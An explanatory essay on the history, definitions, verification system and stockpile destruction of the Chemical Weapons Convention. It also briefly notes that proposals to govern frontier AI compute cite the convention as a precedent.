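# The Chemical Weapons Convention: a verified ban alongside a chemical industry, and its use as a model for limits on frontier AI

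## What the convention set out to do and why civilian industry makes it hard

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons outright and requires its members to destroy any they have. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, and by late 2025 it had 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that members comply. In July 2023 it confirmed that members had destroyed all the chemical weapons stockpiles they had declared. The civilian chemical industry kept running throughout, and it has materials and skills that could be used to make such weapons again.

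A chemical weapon kills or injures through the toxicity of a substance. Modern use began in the First World War, when both sides loaded familiar commercial chemicals into ordinary shells and grenades: chlorine, the choking agent phosgene, and mustard gas, which burns the skin. *Chemical Weapons*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), puts the deaths from chemical weapons in that war at nearly 100,000 and the worldwide casualties since then at more than a million.

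### The 1925 ban on use

Public anger at gas warfare led to the Geneva Protocol, which governments signed on 17 June 1925 and which is still in force. It prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war, but it does not prohibit states from making or storing gas. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, finds two more limits in the wording. The Protocol works like a contract that binds the parties only toward one another, so if one side in a war used gas, the other could lawfully respond with gas, and no party had obligations to a state or insurgent group outside the agreement. Many governments stated both points in formal reservations when they joined.

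A government that wanted a stockpile for retaliation could therefore build one openly, and many did. The share of independent states with an offensive chemical programme peaked just before the Second World War, according to *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (Arms Control Law, 2015), a history of the negotiations.

At the 1925 conference on the arms trade, the American delegate, Theodore Burton, first proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war. The proposal failed because it required a line between war gases and industrial chemicals. A military committee consulted scientists, who answered that peacetime industries used all the necessary materials every day. Professor Mayer of the Collège de France saw very little difference between manufacturing pharmaceuticals and the harmful substances used in war. Professor Zanetti of Columbia University in New York warned that chemical factories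 could switch to war production "almost overnight", which made countries fear and distrust any neighbour with a strong chemical industry.

Burton's proposal was also criticized as unfair, because an export ban would have left the producing countries free to arm themselves while cutting off everyone else. According to Arms Control Law, the committee decided that such a ban would be impracticable in most cases and useless against a country with a developed chemical industry. It instead recommended a universal prohibition of chemical warfare, which led to the Protocol.

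Zanetti was speaking of the factories and war gases of 1925, so "almost overnight" is no guide to how fast a modern plant could convert, but the difficulty remains. Any treaty that covered production as well as use would have to deal with an industry that no government was willing to close.

### From Iraq's attacks to the treaty of 1993

Diplomats took up the problem again in 1968, when a disarmament committee in Geneva put chemical and biological weapons on its agenda. They reached agreement on biological weapons first. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no inspection system. Its members also promised to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, which took two decades longer. One reason inspection mattered more for chemical weapons, according to *Chemical and Biological Weapons’ Disarmament* (Poli, 2022), is that governments considered them a more practical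 military option and would renounce them only under stringent verification. Meanwhile, the weapons spread, and UNODA estimates that some 25 states were developing chemical weapons capabilities by the 1970s and 1980s.

Iraq's gas attacks on Iran in the war of 1980–88 made the talks urgent. A UN report described the attacks in March 1984. One month later the US vice-president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. In a 2010 history of the convention, Walker dates the start of serious negotiation from that moment. The American draft was intrusive for its time. According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, it included mandatory challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any site in a member state at another member's request.

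The end of the Cold War then removed the largest obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union held by far the biggest arsenals and had discussed reductions since the 1970s without much result. In 1989 they agreed to exchange data and test verification, and in 1990 Bush, by then president, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to destroy stocks and stop production. Poli, drawing on an earlier legal study, reports the view that the convention's balance of security, commercial interest and verification was possible only in the political climate of the 1990s. This matters for any proposal to repeat the exercise, because the chemical ban followed a notorious series of attacks and came when the two main possessors had already decided to disarm.

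The Conference on Disarmament adopted the convention's text on 3 September 1992. The convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, and 130 states signed within two days, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history. It was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify in October 1996, and the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The United States had ratified four days earlier, after a long and contentious Senate debate. Russia ratified that November.

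### The bargain

The convention's central promise is in Article I, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Each member promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations for using them, or to help anyone else do what the convention forbids. It must also destroy the weapons it owns, the plants it built to make them, and any weapons it abandoned on another country's territory.

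The opening words of that promise close the largest gap in the Geneva Protocol. Each state commits itself separately, so it stays bound when another state cheats, and it may not answer a gas attack with gas. Zanders reports that most parties to the Protocol have since withdrawn the reservations that preserved a right to retaliate, because those reservations would contradict the newer treaty.

The convention's preamble (full text on PacLII) also expresses a wish to promote free trade in chemicals and the exchange of scientific and technical information for peaceful purposes. Members keep their factories, laboratories and export markets. In return, they declare certain chemicals and plants to the OPCW and admit its inspectors. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends mainly on its purpose. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone holds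 it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose.

This arrangement avoids the problem faced by the delegates of 1925, who looked for a line between substances and found none. It also gives poorer countries a reason to join, since membership no longer means giving up an industry that others keep. But the ban depends on what people intend to do with their chemicals, and inspectors can observe intentions only indirectly.

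### The OPCW, its members and the four states outside

The OPCW's members meet once a year as the Conference of the States Parties, which makes the final decisions on policy and money. Between these meetings, an Executive Council of 41 member states makes decisions. The Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff, does the daily work. It includes the inspectors and answers to a Director-General. In October 2025 the Council recommended Sabrina Dallafior Matter, a Swiss ambassador, as the new Director-General, and the appointment then went to the Conference for approval. She was in office when the Conference met again in November 2026.

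Member states have kept firm control of this machinery. The Secretariat cannot open a case on its own initiative, as the then Director-General reminded members in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). The Secretariat was following allegations that chemical weapons had been used in Sudan's civil war, but no government had sent it a sufficiently substantiated request to do more.

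Each country has a national authority that passes information to The Hague. The convention binds governments, but companies run many of the plants, so without this office the treaty would hardly reach the industry. China, for example, has an implementation office in its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, with further offices in the provinces and in some cities and counties where the chemical industry is strong. It had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Other members have done far less. In November 2025, nearly three decades after the convention took effect, the OPCW counted 131 states with comprehensive national legislation, which left 62 with partial laws or none.

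The convention's 193 members have about 98% of the world's population. Four states remain outside. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. South Sudan's absence looks more like delay than refusal, since its government announced in 2017 that it would join, and the Conference was still admitting it as an observer in November 2025. None of the four has accepted the duty to declare weapons or admit inspectors, so the OPCW cannot tell what they hold. The OPCW acknowledges that the world lives under the threat of chemical weapons for as long as any country may possess them.

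### Zero weapons and the capacity to rebuild

The July 2023 milestone was verified zero, meaning that inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared weapon. This was a large achievement, but it does not rule out undeclared weapons. In August 2026, for example, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria's former government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

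Even if every chemical weapon were destroyed, the means of making new ones would remain. A factory that makes a pesticide ingredient, for example, might be lawful, profitable and open to inspection, but some of its equipment and many of its staff could also be used to make a banned agent. The factory gives its country a latent capacity, meaning the ability to make a banned weapon with factories, materials and skills kept for lawful purposes. Having this capacity breaks no rule, and most industrial countries have it.

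Suppose the government secretly orders the managers to switch production. This move from latent capacity towards usable weapons is called a breakout. A state may also break out openly, by announcing that it no longer considers itself bound by the convention. In either case, the managers still have to adapt the plant, and the army has to fill munitions and prepare troops to use them. To use invented figures, suppose all this takes ten months and foreign governments discover the change after four. They then have six months to protest, impose sanctions, hand out protective equipment or threaten force. The interval between the detection of a breakout and the moment it yields usable weapons is the warning time. Discovery after nine months would leave one month of warning, and there would be none if the first evidence were an attack.

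The convention tries to increase warning time in two ways. Destroying finished munitions and the plants built to make them slows rebuilding, while declarations and inspections are meant to detect it sooner. The convention does not try to abolish latent capacity, because that would mean abolishing much of the chemical industry.

How much warning a ban needs depends on how large a violation must be to matter. Poli cites a common standard for verification, the ability to detect a "militarily significant violation", and notes that it suits weapons with a long lead time. It suits germ weapons badly, because microbes multiply inside their victims and even a small illegal stock could have serious military effects. Chemical agents do not multiply, so an army needs large quantities to use them on a battlefield, which leaves more for inspectors to find. But an attack on one person takes very little,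 and monitoring factories gives scant protection against it. The OPCW's list of documented uses in recent years includes Malaysia and the United Kingdom as well as the wars in Syria and Iraq.

Critics of nuclear abolition have long argued that a ban is unstable when states can rebuild the weapon, because in a crisis each government would fear that its rival had a head start and would hurry to rebuild first. Zanetti's remark about the distrust between chemical neighbours rests on similar reasoning. The Chemical Weapons Convention is such a ban. Many of its member states could make chemical weapons again, yet it has mostly held since it took effect in 1997, though with serious violations. It may have held because inspectors would catch a cheat in time, or because few armies want chemical weapons enough to cheat. If inspection is the reason, other bans could copy it, but a lack of military demand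 would be much harder to reproduce.

People who want limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, look to the convention because they face a similar difficulty. The same computing equipment can be used for both beneficial and dangerous purposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause the training of such models, treats the convention and the OPCW as one of its two strongest precedents, alongside the inspection system for nuclear materials.

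## Defining a banned weapon made from ordinary chemicals

A ban can define a chemical weapon by listing forbidden substances, capping the amount anyone may hold, or forbidding certain purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses all three methods to some extent, but purpose determines what is illegal.

### Lists, quantities and purposes

A list of banned chemicals is clear because a factory manager can look up a substance to see where the company stands, and a chemist can test a sample against it. But chlorine disinfects drinking water, and phosgene is a raw material for plastics. Listing the gases of the First World War would shut down ordinary industries, while omitting them would permit the weapons that had prompted the ban. A list also can't include poisons that nobody has discovered yet.

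A battlefield attack with chlorine takes a lot of it, but so does supplying cities with clean water. A national cap low enough to hamper an army would therefore leave cities without clean water. No workable cap would stop a murderer either, since killing one person takes much less gas.

A ban defined by purpose lets industry keep its chemicals and also covers future poisons, but it makes legality depend on what the owner intends. A committee of 14 governments considered this choice in May 1932, at the disarmament conference in Geneva. According to the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932), the committee concluded that chemicals became weapons only through the way people used them. It refused to list substances by chemical composition, because it wanted to cover those still undiscovered. Instead, it defined them by their harm to living creatures, which meant including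 natural poisons such as curare and snake venom. The committee also declined to exempt the milder gases, because armies would have trouble identifying a gas in the field, and one side might in good faith accuse the other of a violation that had not happened.

The Soviet delegation thought this inadequate. It wanted to stop preparations in peacetime and prohibit as many lethal substances and appliances as possible. A British draft of March 1933, reproduced by Zanders (2015) in *A Century of Chemical Weapons*, went some way towards that. It would have outlawed making, trading or possessing substances suited only to chemical warfare, apart from small amounts for research and protective experiments. For substances that also had peaceful uses, it would have outlawed these activities only if the owner intended to break the ban.

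The conference ended without a treaty, but the idea survived in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The chemical negotiators copied it from that convention, according to *Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, written for a British parliamentary committee in about 2000. Their reasons were the same as in 1932.

Negotiators also spent years trying to sort chemicals by measured toxicity. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) describes a draft with three grades, from "super-toxic lethal" to "other harmful" chemicals, based on the dose that killed half of a group of test animals. Delegations had agreed on the testing procedures by 1982, but the thresholds fitted the history of gas warfare badly, and it seemed that delegations might have to change them to include mustard gas in the top grade. The final definition has no toxicity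 grades.

### Article II, clause by clause

Under Article II, a chemical weapon can be a toxic chemical, an ingredient for one, a munition or device specifically designed to do harm by releasing such a chemical, or equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions. Each counts on its own, so a government cannot escape the ban by keeping nerve agent and empty gas shells in separate depots.

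The Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its "chemical action on life processes", regardless of its origin or how it is made. This excludes explosives, which kill by blast, but includes tear gas and knockout drugs. The definition does not mention plants, so it excludes chemicals that harm only plants. Many delegations had wanted to cover herbicides after the United States used them on a massive scale in Indochina. Bernauer describes a long argument about how to do this without hampering farmers, after which the drafters mentioned herbicides only in the preamble.

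A precursor is any chemical used as a reactant at any stage in the production of a toxic chemical. This definition covers a great many basic industrial materials, and it is workable only because the exception for lawful purposes applies to precursors too.

The clause also names binary weapons, in which two chemicals mix to form the poison while the munition is in flight. The Soviet bloc had pressed for an explicit mention because of the American binary programme, and the United States had replied that the general definition already covered such weapons. Bernauer foresaw a harder problem if the ingredients became less and less toxic, or were even chemicals in wide commercial use, which no government could ban outright. The purpose test would then be the last resort.

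Article II then lists the purposes that the convention does not prohibit:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

An army may therefore use a toxic rocket fuel, or test its gas masks with real nerve agent. The exemption for protection worried Sweden during the negotiations, because troops who attack with gas need masks too. Sweden proposed to permit only protection against an adversary's weapons. It withdrew the proposal while delegations considered a ban on military preparations to use chemical weapons. Article I now contains that ban.

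The "types and quantities" of the chemicals must also fit the lawful purpose for which they are held. For example, a defence laboratory could lawfully keep 50 grams of a nerve agent for testing masks (the figures here are invented). A stock of 50 tonnes would be too much for that purpose and would count as a chemical weapon, even if the director sincerely believed it was for testing masks. An accuser can therefore argue from the types and amounts of chemical without having to prove anyone's intent.

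The definition puts the ban before the exception, so a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it meets the exception's conditions, and its owner must justify holding it. Zanders suggests using the same default for nuclear disarmament. He argues that if governments banned all uranium enrichment except for permitted purposes, they would no longer haggle over how many centrifuges a country may run. But he thinks the method works only after governments have banned the use of the weapon, as they had done for gas in 1925.

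### What the schedules are for

Inspectors cannot visit every site that holds something toxic. The drafters therefore created three lists, called schedules, to direct declarations and inspections to the chemicals that matter most. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out what governments must consider when placing a chemical on a list, mainly its danger as a weapon or an ingredient in one and the extent of its lawful use.

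| Schedule | Danger to the ban | Lawful use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past use or development as a weapon, or high risk | Little or none | Sarin, VX, mustard gas |
| 2 | Significant risk | No large-scale commercial production | The incapacitating agent BZ |
| 3 | Past production or use as a weapon, or some other risk | Large-scale commercial production possible | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |

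The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", in the words of the annex. People can misread them by assuming that every listed chemical is a weapon or that every chemical weapon is listed. Phosgene is on Schedule 3, but companies lawfully make it in bulk. A poison on no schedule is still a chemical weapon if someone holds it in order to kill people.

In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, Walker (2022) counts this separation among the negotiators' key achievements. Walker, who spent 35 years in the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit, calls the treaty "future proof" because it covers toxic chemicals that nobody has yet discovered.

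The novichok nerve agents were on no schedule when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but the attack was still a use of chemical weapons. In November 2019 the Conference of the States Parties agreed to add novichoks and another group of nerve agents to Schedule 1. The change took effect on 7 June 2020 and is the only change to the schedules recorded in the current edition of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Novichoks were already illegal as weapons, and the change made them subject to Schedule 1's declarations, inspections and production limits as well.

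Bernauer had expected the lists to be easier to update than the treaty's definition, and the formal procedure is easier. But the first update took effect 23 years after the convention did, and only after an attack. If the ban had covered only the listed chemicals, novichoks would have been legal weapons until then.

### Chlorine and tear gas

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using any toxic chemical to harm people, including chemicals such as chlorine that are on none of its schedules. Heydenrych explains this rule in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, but also gives chlorine as a notable example of a harmful chemical that the convention does not cover, which is true only of the schedules. A water company's chlorine is lawful, but a cylinder of the same gas becomes a chemical weapon when someone sets it aside for an air force to drop on a village, even before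 any aircraft takes off.

The tear agent CS is a more awkward case because the convention allows some people to use it on others for its toxic effect. Police may use it against a crowd, but Article I forbids soldiers to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". The two uses differ in practice, though it seems odd that a government may use CS on its own citizens but not on an enemy army. Bernauer notes that American forces in Indochina used irritants to make their other weapons more effective. Supporters of a ban also feared that an exchange of tear gas could escalate to something worse. The committee of 1932 had taken much the same position, as it accepted tear gas for police but refused to treat it separately in war.

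The United States and a few others replied during the negotiations that a wartime ban was unrealistic, since many countries would keep large stocks that their armies could easily use. This is a fair warning about enforcement, but it is not a good reason to have no rule, because the same argument would apply to a ban on using chlorine as a weapon.

After the treaty was signed in 1993, some American officials held that its only restriction on riot control agents was the ban on using them in war. Under this reading, a government could have stockpiled as many tear gas shells as it liked. Chayes, Meselson and Smith rejected this reading in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*. Article II defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that rapidly causes irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. Any chemical that does this causes temporary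 incapacitation, so it is a toxic chemical and has to pass the purpose test like any other.

They illustrated the point with a stockpile of howitzer shells full of tear gas. Such shells have no peaceful use in industry or medicine, and police do not use howitzers for riot control. Training troops to protect themselves might justify a few shells, but not a stockpile. Any other military use that comes to mind would be a method of warfare. The shells are therefore chemical weapons, even though the same agent in a police grenade is not. Counting riot control agents as chemicals covered by the ban unless used for a permitted purpose seems the better reading, since Article II does not exempt them. It also lists riot control among the permitted purposes, which would be pointless if these agents needed no permission.

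Governments must declare the chemicals they hold for riot control, and by 2014 they had named 59. The OPCW's scientific advisers found that only 17 of these, including the tear gas CS, met the definition of a riot control agent. Members do not have to accept regular inspections of their holdings. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), the OPCW's head admitted that the Secretariat therefore could not verify that governments used these chemicals only for riot control. By then laboratories had confirmed CS in samples from the front line in Ukraine.

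### The Moscow theatre siege and law enforcement

In October 2002 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol containing a drug related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, and then stormed the building. More than 120 hostages died, most from the effects of the drug. Russia was dealing with hostage-takers on its own territory, which looks like law enforcement. Opioids of this kind are also standard medicines and are not listed in the convention's schedules.

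Whether the convention permits this depends on what counts as "law enforcement". The treaty's phrase is "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which suggests that riot control is only one kind of law enforcement and that police might lawfully use stronger chemicals for other tasks. Chayes and colleagues argued against this reading before the convention took effect. In their view, the "types and quantities" test limits police to chemicals that meet the definition of a riot control agent, except when the state carries out a court's sentence on a prisoner. A fentanyl-like drug does not meet that definition, because a person it knocks unconscious does not recover promptly in fresh air and may stop breathing.

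They also wanted to stop governments from passing off warfare as law enforcement. A state fighting rebels could claim to be enforcing its criminal law, so they proposed that no act should count as law enforcement if it would otherwise be a method of warfare. By the same reasoning, it would not be law enforcement for a government to send its forces to spray chemicals in another country without that country's consent.

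In December 2021 the Conference addressed part of the question by voting, with Russia opposed, that the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not qualify as law enforcement, which the treaty permits. Hospitals and veterinarians can still use these drugs. Because the decision interprets the treaty rather than amending it, a government that voted against it may still dispute the interpretation. But the decision makes it much harder to present another operation like the one in Moscow as ordinary police work.

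### Epibatidine and the question of origin

On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine. They based this on national investigations and analyses of samples from his remains. The OPCW received their statement with a letter to its Director-General, and Russia sent diplomatic notes of its own.

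Epibatidine is not on any of the schedules. It first came from a frog native to South and Central America, and a poison from an animal is a toxin. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans toxin weapons, which raised the question of which treaty applied. During the chemical negotiations, the Soviet bloc had argued for leaving toxins to the biological treaty, while most Western governments wanted both treaties to cover them, partly because the biological treaty had no inspections. In the second half of 1989, the Soviet Union agreed that the chemical treaty would cover the most dangerous toxins.

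The Director-General replied to the five governments on 2 March 2026 that the poison's origin was irrelevant. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the reply relied on Article II's wording about origin and method of production. Any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a use of chemical weapons, whether the chemical comes from an animal or a laboratory. Chemists learned to make epibatidine in the 1990s while looking for new painkillers, but abandoned it because it was too toxic. The Director-General added that Schedule 1 already includes two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, and that the biological treaty can apply to the same case.

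This reply settled a point of law and left the facts of Navalny's death to the member states. The legal point still matters because without it, a government accused of poisoning someone could spend months arguing about whether the poison came from a frog or was made in a laboratory.

### How inspectors can judge a purpose

A ban based on purpose does not go out of date, but it is hard to check. An inspector can identify the liquid in a tank and measure the tank, but can't see what the owner intends to do with it next year, and a government that plans to cheat will have a peaceful explanation ready.

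Inspectors can still infer a good deal about a chemical's purpose. A company that makes far more of an ingredient than it can sell or use has to account for the rest. Packaging is often better evidence, since a chemical loaded into artillery shells is not meant as a pesticide. Equipment can also indicate purpose, though less reliably, and the committee of 1932 observed that only a few devices served chemical warfare alone. Article II also defines a chemical weapons production facility, which includes equipment designed, built or used since 1946 for the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical. The definition also covers equipment for making any other potential weapon for which the country has no lawful use above one tonne a year. A plant for an unlisted nerve agent therefore counts, subject to an exemption for small facilities.

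An everyday object can become suspicious when it is linked to the armed forces. In 2025, experts from Syria's former chemical weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Gas cylinders are common in industry, but the OPCW thought Syria might have to declare these as chemical weapons. When its team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials reported that they had been destroyed at a local scrapyard. The team found parts there that may have come from the cylinders. Where an object is and who has it are often evidence of its purpose, and that evidence is easily lost if the object is moved.

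These clues all work best against an army and do little to expose a poisoner with a small vial, whose purpose may become clear only when the victim falls ill.

Applying the purpose test also falls largely to national governments. The Secretariat's routine monitoring of industry depends heavily on the schedules, which in about 2000 listed 29 individual chemicals and 14 families. For other chemicals, Perry Robinson argued, national authorities were mainly responsible for ensuring that people used toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. He thought this task was neither easy nor cheap, and found Britain's efforts unmatched elsewhere, although even the British authority's report for 1998 did not expressly mention the purpose test. He feared that a crisis might reveal an inspectorate "blind to chemicals not expressly on its control lists". In November 2025, the OPCW's Director-General warned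 members that scientific progress now allowed people to develop and produce toxic chemicals that the Secretariat did not verify, and asked them to treat the matter as a priority.

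## Declaring and destroying the stockpiles

Once a nerve agent is inside a rocket, its purpose is rarely in doubt. The hard part with the stockpiles governments held in the 1990s was finding out how much there was, keeping it in place and destroying it without poisoning the people who lived nearby. Eight states have gone through the convention's procedure for this, and each began by declaring what it had.

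### From declaration to closure

A new member has 30 days to send the OPCW an initial declaration. It has to report whether it has chemical weapons, where it keeps them and exactly what each store contains. It also has to list any plant that has made chemical weapons since 1946 and outline how it will destroy the weapons and plants. Category 1 covers weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, Category 2 covers weapons based on other toxic chemicals, and Category 3 covers empty munitions and equipment.

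Even an honest government may have to correct its figures, because old records are poor and forgotten munitions turn up. The United States amended its declaration six times in 2023, and the last amendment was its 83rd update, according to the OPCW's annual report for that year (OPCW, 2024).

Inspectors visit each store, compare its contents with the list, and attach tags and seals that show whether anyone has opened a bunker or removed anything. From then on, the owner may move the weapons only to destroy them. The exception is for lawful uses such as testing protective equipment, for which members withdrew only 2.9 tonnes of the more than 70,000 tonnes in Category 1.

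Before a destruction plant opens, its owner describes it in detail to the Technical Secretariat, and the two agree on a verification plan. The plan specifies where inspectors may go, which instruments they may read and where they may take samples. Once the plant is running, inspectors stay on site, follow the weapons from the store into the plant, check the operator's records and use monitoring and recording equipment. In 2023 the OPCW spent 2,572 inspector-days at three American destruction plants, more than it spent on all 196 of that year's industry inspections.

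Once a storage site is empty, inspectors return to confirm that nothing is left. They did this at the last two American sites in 2023 and then ended regular verification there. The destruction plants take longer to close. At Blue Grass, in Kentucky, workers spent two more years disposing of contaminated parts, and OPCW teams made their final visit in October 2025.

### What the eight states declared

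Workers at Blue Grass destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) announced the same day that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons since 1997.

| State | Declared stock, in tonnes | Destruction completed |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | About 17 | July 2007 |
| A state that asked not to be named | Not published | July 2008 |
| India | About 1,040 | March 2009 |
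| Syria | About 1,300 | January 2016 |
| Russia | About 40,000 | September 2017 |
| Libya | About 26 of mustard gas and over 1,000 of ingredients | November 2017 |
| Iraq | Remnants, which the total leaves out | March 2018 |
| United States | 27,770 | July 2023 |

Russia and the United States owned about 94% of the total. Nerve agents, mainly VX, sarin and soman, made up about 60% of it, and most of the rest was mustard gas and a similar blistering agent. Iraq had little left to declare when it joined in 2009, because UN inspectors had overseen the destruction of most of its arsenal in the 1990s. It sealed the remnants in their bunkers with concrete.

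Most observers believe the unnamed state is South Korea. The OPCW still refers to it only as "a State Party" because its government asked to keep its name confidential. The convention allowed a country to disarm under full inspection without publicly admitting that it had held chemical weapons, which may have made joining easier.

The declared total changed as countries joined and corrected their figures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, puts it at 71,196 tonnes before Syria joined in 2013. When the OPCW reports that members have destroyed 100% of declared weapons, it means 100% of what they have declared so far.

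### Burning or neutralising

States choose how to destroy their weapons, but the result must be essentially irreversible. They may not dump weapons at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits, which armies had done for decades. States therefore destroyed most of the large stocks in incinerators or neutralisation plants.

At an incineration plant, machines drain the agent from the munition and a furnace burns the agent. Other furnaces treat the explosives and the metal casings, and filters clean the gases before they leave the chimney. The US Army chose this method in the 1980s because one plant could deal with the whole munition. People living nearby worried about what would come out of the chimney if something went wrong.

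Neutralisation breaks down the agent by mixing it with water or another liquid in a closed vessel. Operators can hold and test the resulting liquid before it leaves the plant, which is much harder to do with smoke. But the process produces a large volume of waste that needs further treatment, and it does not deal with explosives or rocket motors. Blue Grass sent its liquid waste to a commercial plant in Texas and rocket motors to an army depot in Alabama, and the OPCW verified their destruction there too. Some of the burden therefore moved from Kentucky to other communities.

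Blue Grass was originally due to get an incinerator. Residents organised against it, and in 1996 Congress ordered the Defense Department to test alternatives, halting work on incinerators in Kentucky and Colorado in the meantime. Both sites eventually used neutralisation instead. The Pueblo plant in Colorado started operating in 2015 and Blue Grass in 2019, while all five of the army's incinerators had finished by early 2012.

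In Kentucky and Colorado, most of the time went on choosing, designing and building the plants, so neutralisation alone does not explain the delay. Neutralisation plants in Maryland and Indiana had finished by 2008, though their task was easier because the agent was in bulk containers, without explosives. Local opposition slowed the programme, but residents had good reason to want a say, since a serious leak would have harmed them first.

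Congress also forbade the army to move chemical weapons from one state to another, so each of the eight mainland stores needed its own plant. This helped raise the cost far above the $1.7 billion or so that the army had expected in 1985, when its deadline from Congress was 1994. The programme reportedly cost more than $50 billion, according to a 2023 speech by Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General from 2010 to 2018, which EuChemS, the European Chemical Society, published. That is about $1.8 million for each tonne the United States declared.

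Russia relied mainly on neutralisation, at seven sites. The United States and other Western countries gave it money and technical help, especially in the early years. Üzümcü, who visited four plants in Russia and four in the United States, reported that no major accident happened during the destruction. He thought the negotiators had clearly underestimated the difficulty. Armies had designed these munitions to survive storage and rough handling until they were used, and nobody had planned for taking them apart.

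### The missed deadlines

The convention required its members to destroy their Category 1 weapons within ten years of its entry into force, by 29 April 2007. The Conference of the States Parties could extend this deadline by up to five years. No possessor met the original deadline, though Albania missed it by less than three months. A year later, members had destroyed just over a third of the declared total, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

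India and the unnamed state finished within shorter extensions. The United States and Russia received the full five-year extension but still did not finish in time. By April 2012, the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia a little over 60%. Libya was also late because a civil war had interrupted its work.

The treaty did not provide for a further extension. Üzümcü recalled lengthy and sometimes fierce debates over what to do. In December 2011 the Conference decided, by 101 votes to one, that the three states should finish destroying their stockpiles in the shortest possible time. They had to set target dates, report regularly on their progress and accept additional scrutiny. Iran, whose soldiers and civilians had suffered Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, cast the only vote against.

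Members had little to gain from a tougher response. A penalty would not have built the plants faster, and a possessor that left the treaty in anger would have ended inspection of its remaining weapons. The treaty also required governments to give the highest priority to public safety and the environment while destroying weapons, so punishing them for working carefully would have been awkward. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States and Russia cited technical complications and environmental concerns when they asked for more time.

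Members could also see that the work was continuing, because both governments were spending heavily and inspectors counted what went into the plants. The remaining weapons were in known stores, so removing them for use would have been easy to notice. A government that was secretly keeping weapons might also have blamed technical problems, but it would have struggled to produce such a steady record of destruction. The weapons awaiting destruction were therefore much less dangerous than an undeclared stock of the same size.

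Üzümcü dismissed the few critical statements as politically motivated. Some probably were, since Iran and the United States were bitter opponents. But the critics had a sound legal point, because the treaty set a final deadline and the two most powerful possessor states missed it without penalty. Other members might have been less patient with a smaller country that had fewer allies.

Patience worked in this case, though the last weapon was destroyed 11 years after the final deadline. Members had destroyed 90% of the declared total by June 2015, according to Chemistry World's *End to chemical weapons in sight*. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, ahead of its committed date of 30 September 2023, according to HDIAC, a US defence information centre.

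### What happened to the factories

Destroying the weapons would have achieved less if states had kept the plants that made them. Fourteen states declared 97 such plants. More states declared plants than stockpiles, because some had ended their programmes and got rid of their weapons before the convention took effect. By the end of 2023 the Director-General had certified 74 of the plants as destroyed and 23 as converted to lawful uses.

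Destroying a chemical weapons plant means physically demolishing its equipment and buildings. A government that wants to convert the plant to civilian use instead has to show a compelling need and get the Conference's approval. It must remove the specialised equipment and the features that distinguish the building from an ordinary factory. The aim is to make the converted plant no easier to turn back to weapons production than other civilian plants. The country still has the latent capacity that comes with any chemical industry.

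Libya joined in 2004, after the deadline for conversions had passed, and wanted to turn its weapons plant at Rabta into a medicine factory. In response, the other members relaxed the rules so that states joining late could still convert plants. The change gave Libya a civilian benefit from disarming, but it left a former weapons plant standing in a country that soon became unstable.

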